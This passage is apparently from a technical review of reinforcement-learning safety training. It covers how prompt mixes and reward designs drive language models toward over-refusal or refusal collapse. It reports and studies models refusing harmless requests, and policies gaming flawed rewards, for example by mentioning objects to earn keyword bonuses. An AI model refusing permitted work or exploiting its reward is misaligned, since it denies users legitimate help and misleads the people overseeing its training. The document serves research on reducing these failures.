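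### The TARS ablation

Kim and colleagues tested borderline prompts during reinforcement learning. In their standard prompt sets, the ordinary prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, and the borderline ones came from the easier part of OR-Bench. They also trained models without the OR-Bench prompts. Including those prompts maintained safety, and it reduced refusals in the models trained on 50%, 70% and 90% harmful prompts.

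The result appears as a plot, without figures for the size of the gain. It is also unclear whether ordinary prompts replaced the missing borderline ones. If they did, the ablation tests how much it matters that harmless prompts resemble harmful ones, with the number of harmless prompts held constant. If not, the sets without borderline prompts also had a higher share of harmful ones, which could explain part of the difference.

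The gain at the 90% share is the most informative. That set had 100 borderline prompts and 1,800 harmful ones. If the policy couldn't tell the two kinds apart at all, 100 prompts would have been far too few to make answering worthwhile. So the borderline prompts probably helped the policy learn the difference, as well as increasing the penalty for refusing.

The number of borderline prompts a set needs is less clear. A tenth of Kim and Kumar's harmless prompts came from OR-Bench, compared with half in TARS. Their final model still had a better balance of safety and refusal than the TARS model of the same size, but they also changed the reward, so the comparison can't show that a tenth is enough in general.

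Including borderline prompts doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Reflection AI trained Beam on harmless, grey-area and harmful tasks together, but in its conversational tests, compliance with harmless requests still tended to fall during reinforcement learning before recovering in a later stage. In early versions, the company also enlarged the safety teacher model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters without changing the data or recipe. Over-refusal fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the pass rate on harmful requests dropped by 3.1%. A prompt that confuses a small model may be easy for a large one, so a fixed collection of borderline prompts will suit some policies better than others.

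### Refusal triggers

The cluster calculation assumes that the policy confuses some harmless prompts with harmful ones. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, offer an explanation of which ones. Most of the wording in a harmful prompt is harmless. One of their examples asks for help creating a testimonial video in which actors pose as genuine customers. Only the deception is objectionable, but a model that learns to refuse the whole request may also associate refusal with making a video, endorsing a product, or the words "Can you help me". They call such cues refusal triggers.

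To extract the triggers, the researchers asked GPT-4o to list the harmless events in each harmful training prompt and rewrite the prompt to include only those events. For example, a request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o was willing to answer it.

They then used supervised fine-tuning to train an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refuses very little. Before training, it refused 3.6% of the rewritten prompts. After training on harmful prompts alone, it refused all of them, and when harmless data carried 80% of the weight, it still refused 71%. Refusals fell to as low as 45% on looser paraphrases, which dropped more of the original detail. Before training, refusals ranged only from 2.0% to 3.6% across the different wordings, so the pattern comes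 from what the model learned. In a related analysis of Llama 2, the everyday requests that the trained model refused were also closer to the triggers in its internal representations than the ones it answered, but this correlation is weaker evidence than the paraphrase test.

As a remedy, Xue and colleagues made 248 harmless training examples from the triggers and compared them with about 22,000 from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions. The first table gives their results for supervised fine-tuning of the uncensored Llama 3 model.

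| Supervised fine-tuning | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Mathematics problems refused (GSM-8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SorryBench requests not refused | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

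The model trained with the Alpaca data came close to refusal collapse, even on school mathematics, despite having about 90 times as many harmless examples as in the matched run. A Qwen model showed the same pattern less severely, as did Llama 2 in a variant where the model learns to refuse even after it has begun its reply by agreeing.

Xue and colleagues also tried less closely matched data in the supervised setting. When they built the harmless examples from paraphrases that could drop one element of the original trigger, refusals of the everyday requests rose from 21% to 55%. With the loosest paraphrases, refusals reached 60%, about the same as with Alpaca. This is a surprisingly large effect for so small a change in wording, and it would be worth repeating the experiment before anyone relies on it. If the result holds up, harmless data has to match the harmful prompts very closely to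 help.

For the reinforcement learning condition, they trained the same uncensored Llama 3 model using PPO, a rule-based reward and a KL penalty.

| Reinforcement learning | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| Mathematics problems refused (GSM-8K) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 10.0% | 67.0% | 18.0% |
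| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmful SorryBench requests not refused | 85.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% |

In this experiment, the model trained with generic data behaved normally on everyday requests and mathematics but refused nearly all of the most suspicious-looking harmless prompts. The cluster calculation predicts this pattern when a set has plenty of ordinary prompts and few borderline ones. However, the experiment has no run on harmful prompts alone, so it can't show that the Alpaca prompts prevented a wider collapse.

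Matched data cut refusals of the harmless JailbreakBench prompts by 49 points, but the model also failed to refuse about three times as many harmful SorryBench requests. On HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, the share it failed to refuse rose from 0.3% to 9.7%. It is unclear whether matched data shifted the trade-off curve between safety and over-refusal or moved the model along it, since testing this would require training on several mixes for each kind of data. The safety loss may be smaller than it looks, because Xue and colleagues counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, even if the reply was careful and harmless.

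### Can a developer leave harmless prompts out?

Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that GRPO can work without harmless prompts. They trained their Llama model only on harmful prompts, about 800 plain and 800 disguised. In the supervised stage that followed, however, they considered harmless examples "critical" as a counterweight.

The distinction makes some sense, because supervised training pushes the model towards the refusals in its data at every step, whatever the model already does. GRPO pushes it towards refusing only when a group is mixed, and few of these groups were. Yet Kim and colleagues also used GRPO on harmful prompts alone, and their policy collapsed. Either the two set-ups differ in some way that matters, or the damage in CHASE went unmeasured.

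The reward function doesn't explain this, because it rewarded only refusals. The bonus for well-reasoned refusals may have prevented the curt stock replies that Kim and colleagues saw, but it didn't discourage long, thoughtful refusals of harmless questions.

Markasserithodi and colleagues credit low-rank adaptation with preventing the model from forgetting how to help, because it freezes the original weights. But the trained addition to those weights affects the model's output on every prompt, including harmless ones. The model could therefore still learn a general habit of refusing, although freezing the weights limits how much its behaviour can change.

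The starting model and the amount of training are better explanations. Llama 3.1 8B already refused the plain requests and answered ordinary ones well. Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had only just learned to reason about safety, and small models tend to separate harmful and borderline prompts less well. The CHASE run was also short, with about 19,000 scored responses (two passes over roughly 1,600 prompts, with six rollouts each) against 48,000 in a TARS run. By the end, the policy still complied with 52% of the disguised requests, so it was some way from the behaviour that would earn the most reward.

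The KL weight of 0.05, fifty times the one in TARS, would have slowed the drift further but could not have stopped it indefinitely. In the textbook formula given earlier, a gain of 0.55 from refusing, the smallest the CHASE reward allowed, multiplies the odds of refusal by $e^{0.55/0.05}$, or about 60,000. That figure is only a rough guide because GRPO rescales advantages, but a longer run would probably have pushed the policy much further towards refusing.

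The larger problem is that only a test of over-refusal between GRPO and the supervised stage could support the claim, and Markasserithodi and colleagues report none. The finished model answered 100 ordinary requests, but this is weak evidence because the requests came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless examples for the supervised stage.

Its behaviour on XSTest looks like a case of refusal triggers. It answered 96% of harmless questions about public figures' privacy and 76% of requests for definitions, but only 16% of questions about fictional characters' privacy and 8% of questions set in games or stories. The disguised training prompts relied heavily on fiction and role play, and Alpaca's general instructions evidently did not undo the association between fiction and refusal. Markasserithodi and colleagues defend the pattern because attackers also often use fictional framing,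 but it would be a serious fault for a developer whose users write novels or play games.

CHASE suggests that a short GRPO run on a well-trained model may avoid refusal collapse without harmless prompts, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary under GRPO in general.

### What can go wrong with borderline data

If a harmful prompt gets into the borderline set, the policy is rewarded for answering it. Cui and colleagues' vote wrongly accepted 16% of harmful prompts when they checked it against expert labels. Their estimate that 1.8% of accepted prompts are harmful assumes that 10% of the rewrites were harmful, and they say the true rate was lower. At 1.8%, about nine of the 500 borderline prompts in the TARS set with 50% harmful prompts would be mislabelled, which is unlikely to matter much. But if a team used a cruder rewriting model and 30% of its rewrites were harmful, 6.7% of the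 prompts accepted by the same vote would be harmful.

Reusing the prompts that the vote rejects is a less obvious hazard. The vote also wrongly rejected 4% of the safe prompts. Out of 1,000 rewrites, 100 of them harmful, it would reject 84 harmful prompts and 36 safe ones, so 30% of the rejects would be harmless. The second check recovers some of the safe ones, but a developer who used the remaining rejects as harmful training prompts would teach the policy to refuse the kind of question it most needs to answer.

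Training data can also overlap with the tests. OR-Bench's hard subset comes from the same 80,000 prompts as the rest, so a model trained on the full collection has trained on some of the test prompts. Removing the hard prompts may not be enough, because Mixtral wrote five versions of each harmful request, and other versions of the removed prompts could remain in the training set. Keeping all five versions on the same side of the split would be safer. Kim and colleagues trained on the easier part of OR-Bench and tested on XSTest, whose prompts differ in style.

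The TARS paper also found that circuit breakers, a rival defence that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful requests, had XSTest in its training data. When retrained without it, the Llama version performed slightly worse than TARS, and the Mistral version refused a great deal, often by producing gibberish.

Borderline data can also teach a policy to comply with disguised harmful requests. A policy that learns to answer alarming questions when they come with an innocent explanation may also answer them when the explanation is false. This may partly explain the rise in harmful compliance with Xue and colleagues' matched data. An ordinary safety test could miss the problem. *It's Just a Small Weapon (2026)* describes models that were rewarded for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics, and their rate of harmful answers to the plainly worded versions stayed low throughout.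 A developer who adds borderline prompts therefore needs to test the model on disguised harmful requests as well as plain ones.

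## Can a better reward do the work of a balanced prompt set?

Harmless prompts limit refusals only if the reward scores refusing them clearly below answering them. Otherwise, even a balanced prompt set can lead to refusal collapse. Mu and colleagues at OpenAI saw this happen with safety prompts that included as many to answer as to refuse.

### A collapse on a balanced prompt set

For their baseline, the team trained a reward model on human comparisons. Annotators who knew the safety policy collected four responses to each safety prompt and rated each one from 1 to 7. When a prompt called for a refusal, a perfect refusal earned 7 and a response with disallowed content earned 1. These comparisons made up about 1% of the reward model's training data. The rest were comparisons of helpfulness alone, from conversations without unsafe requests.

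The first run mentioned earlier used this reward model, and its policy refused every prompt it should have answered. The team traced the fault to the human data for those prompts. The instructions asked annotators for diverse responses but did not say how often one of the four responses to a prompt should be a refusal, and only a third of the prompts that should be answered had a poorly rated refusal. The data therefore contained three well-rated refusals for every poorly rated one, and the reward model learned to score a refusal of a harmless prompt almost as highly as a helpful answer.

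The reward lost by refusing a harmless prompt, $d$, was close to zero. Suppose that refusing a harmful prompt gains 1 and refusing a harmless one loses 0.02. In any cluster of prompts that the policy can't tell apart, refusing then raises the average reward unless the cluster has more than 50 harmless prompts for every harmful one. A developer could hardly fix that by adding harmless prompts. A penalty this small also does little to stop refusals from spreading, through shared parameters, to harmless prompts that the policy can tell apart from harmful ones.

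To repair the preference data, the team took every prompt that the model should answer and replaced one of the flawed responses with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50. The next policy no longer refused everything, but it still refused too often. For example, it responded with an apology and a refusal when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball. Fifty stock refusals may be too few to teach a reward model to penalise refusals of harmless requests however they are worded, though the team did not test this.

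They found the fault only after a full PPO run. They then compared the reward model's average scores for answers and refusals on harmless prompts, which would have exposed the fault if they had done it before training.

### Scoring refusals by rule

The team's alternative was the rule-based reward, which scores safety separately from the reward model. For each response to a safety prompt, a second language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each proposition in a list is true. The propositions are simple statements such as "the response contains a short apology", "the response states an inability to comply" and "the response criticises the user".

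The prompt's label determines which propositions are desirable, and rules combine them into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. The probabilities of the propositions and classes become features $\phi_i$ of the response $c$ to the prompt $p$, and the total reward is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{helpful}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c).$$

To set the weights $w_i$, the team had a model write four responses to each training prompt. For a prompt to refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the disallowed content. For each pair in which response $a$ should outrank response $b$, the fitting procedure minimises

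$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p,b) - R_{\text{total}}(p,a)\big),$$

which reaches zero only when the better response scores at least 1 higher. Each type of prompt needs about 20 weights, so the fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and roughly 300 prompts per category proved enough.

The first reward model lacked that margin. The fit is designed to produce a gap of at least 1 on both kinds of prompt. If $s$, the reward gained by refusing a harmful prompt, and $d$ were both exactly 1, refusing a cluster would increase the reward only when more than half of its prompts were harmful. The penalty also applies as soon as the policy samples a refusal of a harmless prompt, whether or not an annotator ever rated a similar one.

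The table compares three large policies. The first two columns come from the team's blind human evaluation, and the third from the automatic WildChat check described earlier.

| Training for safety | Harmless prompts answered | Responses free of unsafe content | WildChat replies free of unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 98.1% | 93.6% | 69.3% |
| Repaired human data | 84.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
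| Rule-based reward | 97.0% | 97.3% | 96.0% |

The rule-based policy answered almost as many harmless prompts as the policy without safety training. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 74.4% against 75.9%, a gap that random variation could explain. But it was less safe than the human-data policy. If all its unsafe responses in the human evaluation were to the 70 harmful prompts, it failed on about ten of them, or one in seven. Its failure rate on WildChat appears lower, at about one in 25, but an automatic filter chose those prompts and some may not have called for a refusal.

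These three policies can't show whether the rules moved the policy along its trade-off curve or shifted the curve. Further runs with medium-sized policies are more informative, but two column headings seem to be swapped in the appendix table that lists them. As printed, the human-data policy answers 99.3% of harmless prompts and is often unsafe, the reverse of the main results. With the headings exchanged, most rows match the team's description, but the two rows for a reward model trained on outdated safety data match it as printed. The table below corrects for this.

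| Reward for the medium-sized policy | Responses free of unsafe content | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 84.9% | 95.6% |
| Human safety data | 99.3% | 75.3% |
| Human safety data plus rules | 96.2% | 91.7% |
| Outdated safety data | 96.8% | 80.1% |
| Outdated safety data plus rules | 97.9% | 90.8% |
| Helpfulness plus rules | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Helpfulness plus rules, weights set by hand | 96.2% | 90.3% |
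| Helpfulness plus rules, hand-set weights times ten | 98.6% | 87.7% |

Adding rules to the outdated reward model improved both measures, so the rules shifted the curve there. The last row also suggests a shift, since that policy was almost as safe as the one trained on human data and answered 12 percentage points more of the harmless prompts.

The hand-set weights, by contrast, mostly traded safety against answering harmless prompts. Multiplying them by ten gained 2.4 points on safety and lost 2.6 points on answering harmless prompts. The threshold calculation suggests why. The hand-set reward was 1 for an ideal response, −1/3 for an unwanted but harmless one and −1 for disallowed content. Refusing a harmful prompt therefore gained 2 and refusing a harmless one lost 4/3, which gives a threshold of 40%. The helpfulness reward model probably favours answering both kinds of prompt, which raises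 the threshold, and larger rule weights reduce that effect.

### How good the grader has to be

A rule-based reward is only as accurate as its grader. Mu and colleagues measured how often a flawed response outscored the ideal one under graders of four sizes. The smallest grader used about 0.001% as much training compute as the largest.

| Type of prompt | Smallest grader | Small | Medium | Largest |
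|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | 5.2% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Soft refusal | 23.2% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Answer | 32.7% | 17.3% | 5.4% | 1.5% |

Graders of every size made errors most often on prompts that should be answered. Policies trained with smaller graders refused more harmless prompts but were about equally safe. A weak grader therefore damages the part of the reward that prevents over-refusal but barely affects the part that teaches refusal. Recognising a stock refusal is easier than judging whether an answer is complete and accurate. Even the largest grader judged full compliance correctly only 82.9% of the time, compared with 98.3% for a statement of inability to comply.

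Suppose the correct reward is always 1 or 0, but the grader reverses it 5% of the time on harmful prompts and 20% of the time on harmless ones. Refusing a harmful prompt then earns 0.95 on average and complying earns 0.05, so $s$ is 0.9. Answering a harmless prompt earns 0.8 and refusing it earns 0.2, so $d$ is 0.6. The threshold for refusing a cluster falls from 50% harmful prompts to 40%, so the developer needs 1.5 harmless prompts in the cluster for every harmful one, instead of one.

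Random grading errors affect GRPO too, even though its normalisation cancels the scale of the reward. In a group split evenly between answers and refusals, the errors leave the spread of rewards about the same but narrow the gap between the two average rewards, so an answer's expected advantage falls from 1 to about 0.6. So, up to a point, a better grader and a larger supply of borderline prompts can substitute for each other.

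The team labelled 518 responses by hand and used them to tune the grader's instructions. Average accuracy on this set rose with grader size, from 43.8% to 68.1%, 74.8% and 93.6%, though these figures may be too high because the team tuned on the same set. The medium grader was right about statements of inability to comply only 29.1% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the small grader, yet its final rankings were better. A grader whose errors are consistent still provides information, and the fitted weights can partly correct for those errors. The more useful check is therefore how the complete reward ranks good and bad responses, shown in the table above. The team computed it on prompts they had kept out of the fit.

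### Making a blunt refusal lose on harmful prompts

Even with a perfect grader, the rules for hard refusals give the highest reward to a one-sentence apology. OpenAI's later safe-completion training, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, also changes the reward on harmful prompts.

Two reward models each score a response between 0 and 1. The safety model gives 1 to a response that complies with the content policy, 0 to a severe or definite violation, and something in between to a mild one. The helpfulness model gives credit for doing what the user asked, and also for offering useful alternatives or explaining a refusal clearly. The reward is the product of the two scores:

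$$r = h \cdot s_{\text{safe}}.$$

The scores in this table are invented, but they show how the product changes the incentives.

| Response | Reward on a harmful prompt | Reward on a harmless lookalike |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt refusal | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 |
| Full answer | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

A blunt refusal is never the best response here, but the share of harmful prompts still determines whether the policy should answer or refuse with alternatives. When the policy can't distinguish the harmful prompts in a cluster from the harmless ones, refusing with alternatives beats answering once more than half of them are harmful. Past that point, the policy would over-refuse, but it would still offer the user alternatives.

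The safe-completion reward also removes one source of labelling error. Kim and colleagues' reward and the rule-based one both reward refusing a prompt labelled harmful, even if the label is wrong. In safe-completion training, reward models judge the response against a written specification for the prompt's safety category, and no separate label says whether to refuse. The researchers argue that such labels make models brittle. OpenAI's o3, which they had trained to refuse, fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting a firework material but refused a blunter question that asked for the same information.

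OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour at the same time. Instead of judging whether the request sought instructions for wrongdoing, it now judges whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, so a question about how car thieves work can get a broad overview. Such a change lowers the share of prompts that call for a refusal without altering the prompt set.

The researchers trained two models similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with four responses per prompt. The safe-completion model was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about equally safe on the rest. Graders rated the helpfulness of the safe responses from 1 to 4, where 1 covers a hard refusal. The safe-completion model scored more than a full point higher on malicious prompts,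 and its gains on benign and dual-use prompts were significant but small.

The large gain therefore came from better refusals on prompts where refusing was right. The result is weaker evidence about over-refusal, where the measured improvement was small. The helpfulness ratings cover only the responses that graders judged safe, so the two models' averages come from different sets of responses. Both models received the same amount of safety training, and the researchers did not vary the share of harmful prompts in this comparison.

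### Keeping safety updates away from harmless prompts

The remedies so far change which response earns the most. Others limit how far training on harmful prompts disturbs behaviour on harmless ones.

*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* does both in a method called Beacon. A reward model scores each response separately for safety, utility and honesty. On a harmful prompt, the reward is the safety score. On a harmless prompt, it is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three scores. Suppose a refusal of a harmless question scores 0.95 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.6 for honesty. Its reward is the average, 0.55. An answer with scores of 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 gets 0.8.

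Taking the lower value also means that a low safety score caps the reward. If the reward model mistakes an answer about killing a Python process for something dangerous and scores its safety at 0.4, the answer gets 0.4 and the refusal scores higher. With an average of the three scores, the answer would have got 0.65 and still beaten the refusal. This reward is therefore least reliable on the borderline prompts that matter most for over-refusal.

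Beacon's second protection is an extra KL penalty that applies only to harmless prompts and keeps the policy close to its behaviour before safety training. The penalty's weight is 1, a thousand times the 0.001 that several other teams use for their general penalty, although such weights are not always comparable across implementations. In an ablation on Qwen3-8B, the researchers removed each protection in turn and measured refusals of XSTest's harmless prompts.

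| Protections for harmless prompts | XSTest refusals |
|---|---|
| Neither | 14.4% |
| Extra KL penalty only | 7.8% |
| Separate reward only | 6.6% |
| Both | 1.2% |

Each protection roughly halved the refusals, and together they removed nearly all of them. The safety scores from the same ablation are harder to use because they seem to be averaged differently from those in the main results. The main results average the safety error over four benchmarks, one of which is XSTest refusals. With that average, the run with a 14.4% refusal rate would have an error of at least 3.6%, but its reported error is 2.36%.

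The main results allow a cleaner comparison with plain GRPO. The harmful-response rate here is the average over the same three benchmarks as before, excluding XSTest.

| Model | Harmful responses, GRPO → Beacon | XSTest refusals, GRPO → Beacon |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 13.0% → 8.2% | 25.6% → 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 30.8% → 21.5% | 6.4% → 0.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.0% → 2.1% | 2.0% → 1.2% |
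| Qwen3-4B | 33.0% → 1.9% | 0.8% → 1.2% |

Beacon improved both measures on three of the four models, and the fourth refused only one more prompt out of 250, so Beacon improved the tradeoff between them. Part of the safety gain comes from supervised training on safe reference answers, which the plain baseline lacked. The baseline also probably rewarded safety alone on every prompt, as discussed earlier, so the comparison may overstate what Beacon would add to a reward that already scored helpfulness.

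Kim and Kumar faced the same problem with their reward for harmful reasoning, which, as described earlier, kept driving updates after the answers had become safe. They first tried dropping every rollout whose answer already had the top safety score. This made the reasoning less harmful, the opposite of what they wanted, because the remaining updates rewarded only safer answers, which tend to follow safer reasoning.

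The final method, SEAR, gives each rollout two advantages. Reasoning scores set the advantage for the reasoning tokens, and answer scores set it for the answer tokens. GRPO normalises each with its own mean and standard deviation, so a small reasoning score can no longer dominate the update to the answer. SEAR leaves rollouts with a zero answer advantage out of the update entirely, so a harmful prompt stops changing the policy once all its answers score the same.

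Kim and Kumar compared SEAR with two other rewards, using the same data and starting model. They measured safety by the defence success rate against two attacks, and compliance on three sets of harmless prompts that look alarming. SEAR's combined score was 0.930, against 0.910 for a single reward that mixed reasoning and answer, and 0.892 for one that scored only the answer. For each method, they averaged the weights of four training runs, so the difference is less likely to be due to one lucky run.

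The combined score is the quadratic mean, $\sqrt{(a^2+b^2)/2}$, where $a$ is the defence success rate and $b$ the compliance rate. A policy that refuses everything ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) still scores 0.71, whereas the F1 score used by Mu and colleagues would give it zero. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both measures, or 100% defence success with 85% compliance. The gain of 0.038 over the answer-only reward is encouraging, but by itself it doesn't show how much of the improvement was in over-refusal.

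### Weighting the worst rollouts

Another proposal changes how training averages the rewards. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* introduces FRPO, which replaces the average reward on a prompt with

$$-\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\lambda}\big].$$

A large λ gives almost the ordinary average, while a small one gives low-reward rollouts much more influence, so the policy learns to avoid occasional bad responses. The researchers designed the method to preserve safety training when someone later fine-tunes the model on other data. With λ at 0.2, their models kept refusing harmful requests better than GRPO-trained models after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics.

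Over-refusal is a different problem, and the formula suggests that FRPO would not do much for it. If the reward for each response is fixed, a policy that always refuses a given prompt earns the same reward every time, and so does one that always answers it. Giving low rewards more weight then changes neither policy's total, so the threshold share for refusing a cluster stays the same.

The formula penalises inconsistency, which works against careful answers on harmful prompts. The careful answer in the earlier example usually earned 1 and averaged 0.92, but its FRPO value is only about 0.63 at λ = 0.2, while a refusal still earns 1. On harmless prompts, the formula penalises occasional refusals. If a policy earns 0.8 for an answer and 0.1 for a refusal, and refuses one time in ten, its average is 0.73 and its FRPO value about 0.51. FRPO should therefore make refusals more consistent on prompts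 the policy recognises as harmful and rarer on prompts it recognises as harmless, but it should not help on prompts where the policy mistakes one kind for the other.

The way the method calculates advantages could help more. Both FRPO and its GRPO baseline subtract the group's average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Rewards that range from 0.50 to 0.52 then give advantages no larger than 0.02, whereas standard GRPO would rescale them to a standard deviation of 1. Small differences in reward among safe answers to harmful prompts would no longer drive large updates. Larger rewards and penalties would also produce larger updates, so a developer could correct an unbalanced mix by penalising refusals of harmless prompts more heavily.

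### How reward errors bring over-refusal back

Random grading errors weaken the incentive to answer, but consistent errors can reverse it. If a reward always scores refusals above answers on a certain kind of harmless prompt, every extra prompt of that kind trains the policy to refuse.

The simplest reward used by Yao and colleagues had this fault on ambiguous questions. They also tried two more detailed rewards. One matched keywords in the response against a reference answer, which removed most of the advantage of refusing. The other also used keywords to check whether the response cited visual evidence. The table gives the share of the 2-billion-parameter policy's responses that a large judge model classified as exploiting the reward.

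| Reward | Clear-cut questions | With ambiguous questions |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to answer or refuse only | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Plus match with reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Plus keyword check for evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% |

Ambiguous questions increased exploitation under all three rewards, which seems to conflict with the TARS result that borderline prompts reduce over-refusal. The results differ because Kim and colleagues scored answers to borderline prompts for helpfulness, so a refusal should have lost reward, whereas the reward in the multimodal experiments was unreliable on the ambiguous questions. Yao and colleagues conclude that adding ambiguous examples without improving the reward makes exploitation worse.

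The third row also shows that a more elaborate reward can be worse. The keyword check created a new exploit, because the policy could earn the bonus by mentioning objects without looking for them. Replacing the keywords with a judge model that assesses the evidence reduced exploitation, but the researchers tested this on questions about charts, so it is uncertain how well it would work for refusals.

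A larger policy did not solve the problem. Under the simplest reward, exploitation fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion, but at the larger size the judge preferred the response from before reinforcement learning in 54.9% of comparisons. With reference answers in the reward, that figure was 26.4%.

The researchers also ran a stress test with a deliberately bad reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. Under GRPO, the judge classified 48–53% of responses as exploiting the reward. Under RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not rescale the result, the figure was 67–68%. GRPO's normalisation probably explains its lower rate, because a gap of 6 points produces the same advantages as a gap of 1. But normalisation only slows the damage, because a refusal that earns the most reward still has the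 highest advantage in its group.

### What still depends on the share

None of these rewards would make it safe to train on harmful prompts alone. The rule-based penalty for refusing a harmless prompt never applies if the set has no harmless prompts, and neither do Beacon's separate reward and extra KL penalty. Kim and Kumar kept harmless prompts in their set to prevent a collapse into refusals. Safe-completion training should discourage curt refusals even without harmless prompts, but the policy could still learn to respond to ordinary questions with alternatives instead of answers.

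When the set includes harmless prompts, the size of $d$ matters most. Raising it from almost nothing to about the size of $s$ moves the threshold for a cluster from around 2% to around 50%, which no realistic change in the mix could achieve. This is why repairing the reward model fixed the OpenAI run. The rules, Beacon's two protections and SEAR's separate advantages further improved the balance on a given prompt set, so they appear to shift the trade-off curve. Multiplying the hand-set rule weights, or the safety reward under PPO, mainly moves the policy along the existing curve. FRPO fits neither group because it improves safety after later fine-tuning.

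A better reward can shift the curve, but results still depend on the share of harmful prompts, as the ratio experiments by Mu and colleagues showed for the rule-based reward. In theory, safe-completion training is the most likely to weaken that dependence, because it rewards useful content on every prompt and needs no label for whether to refuse. Testing this would require a sweep like the one in TARS, with the same policy trained on several shares of harmful prompts under both the old reward and the new one.

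## How are shares chosen and monitored in practice?

Most published shares of harmful prompts come from small research runs that trained a model for safety and little else. The teams usually picked one mix and kept it, so their choices are better evidence of common practice than of which share works best.

### Published mixes

An even split is a common choice. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* adapts the TARS prompts into a set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless prompts, with the harmless half included to avoid over-refusal. All the harmless prompts come from OR-Bench, whereas Kim and colleagues had mixed borderline prompts with ordinary ones. The helpfulness reward on the OR-Bench prompts rose slightly during training, which the researchers took as a sign that the models were not over-refusing, but this measurement covers only the kind of harmless prompt used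 in training.

Other teams used larger shares of harmful prompts. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) describes GRPO training of a 3-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 prompts, of which 400 were benign, 400 were jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) and 200 tried to make it leak information. The model was meant to refuse the last two kinds, which made up 60% of the set, compared with 45% in the earlier supervised stage. Its behavior on benign prompts was tested on 300 prompts from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations, so extra refusals of borderline prompts could have gone unnoticed.

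*Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a prompt set made up entirely of harmful prompts. The researchers had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model answer harmful prompts from WildJailbreak eight times each, and kept a prompt only if some answers were safe and others unsafe. This left 13,700 prompts when the model reasoned before answering and 6,700 when it did not.

*We Fine-Tuned a 3B Model to Refuse Prompt Injections*, an informal account by a practitioner named Pappas, describes two GRPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter model meant to spot attacks on other AI systems. In the first run, 68% of the 8,344 prompts were malicious. For the second, Pappas cut the malicious prompts to roughly the same number as the benign ones.

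Reflection AI published a mix for a much larger model, Beam. Safety tasks had a fixed 5% weight in the reinforcement learning of Beam's "alignment teacher", a version of the model trained for safety, accuracy and helpfulness. Within that 5%, harmful tasks outnumbered harmless ones five to one.

| Run | Algorithm | Prompts | To refuse | Harmless | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | PPO | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Reward model trained on both kinds of preference |
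| Mu and colleagues, 2024 | PPO | 5,871 for safety, plus a helpfulness set | 3,192 | 2,679 | Helpfulness model plus rules |
| Kim and colleagues, 2025 | GRPO | 2,000 | 10% to 90% | Half ordinary, half borderline | Separate safety and helpfulness scores |
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025 | GSPO, a relative of GRPO | 13,700 or 6,700 | 100% | None | Includes a guard model's safety rating |
| *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, 2026 | GRPO and FRPO | 2,000 | 50% | 50%, all borderline | Separate safety and helpfulness scores |
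| Markasserithodi and colleagues, 2026 | GRPO | About 1,600 | 100% | None | Quality of refusal |
| *AUDITPLAN*, 2026 | GRPO | About 1,000 | 60% | 40% | Several components, normalised per batch |
| Reflection AI, 2026 | GRPO | Safety tasks are 5% of the mix | 4.2% of the mix | 0.8% of the mix, plus all non-safety tasks | Pass or fail, from a judge model |
| Pappas, first run | GRPO | 8,344 | 68% | 32% | Keyword rules |
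| Pappas, second run | GRPO | 6,114 | About 50% | About 50% | Keyword rules |

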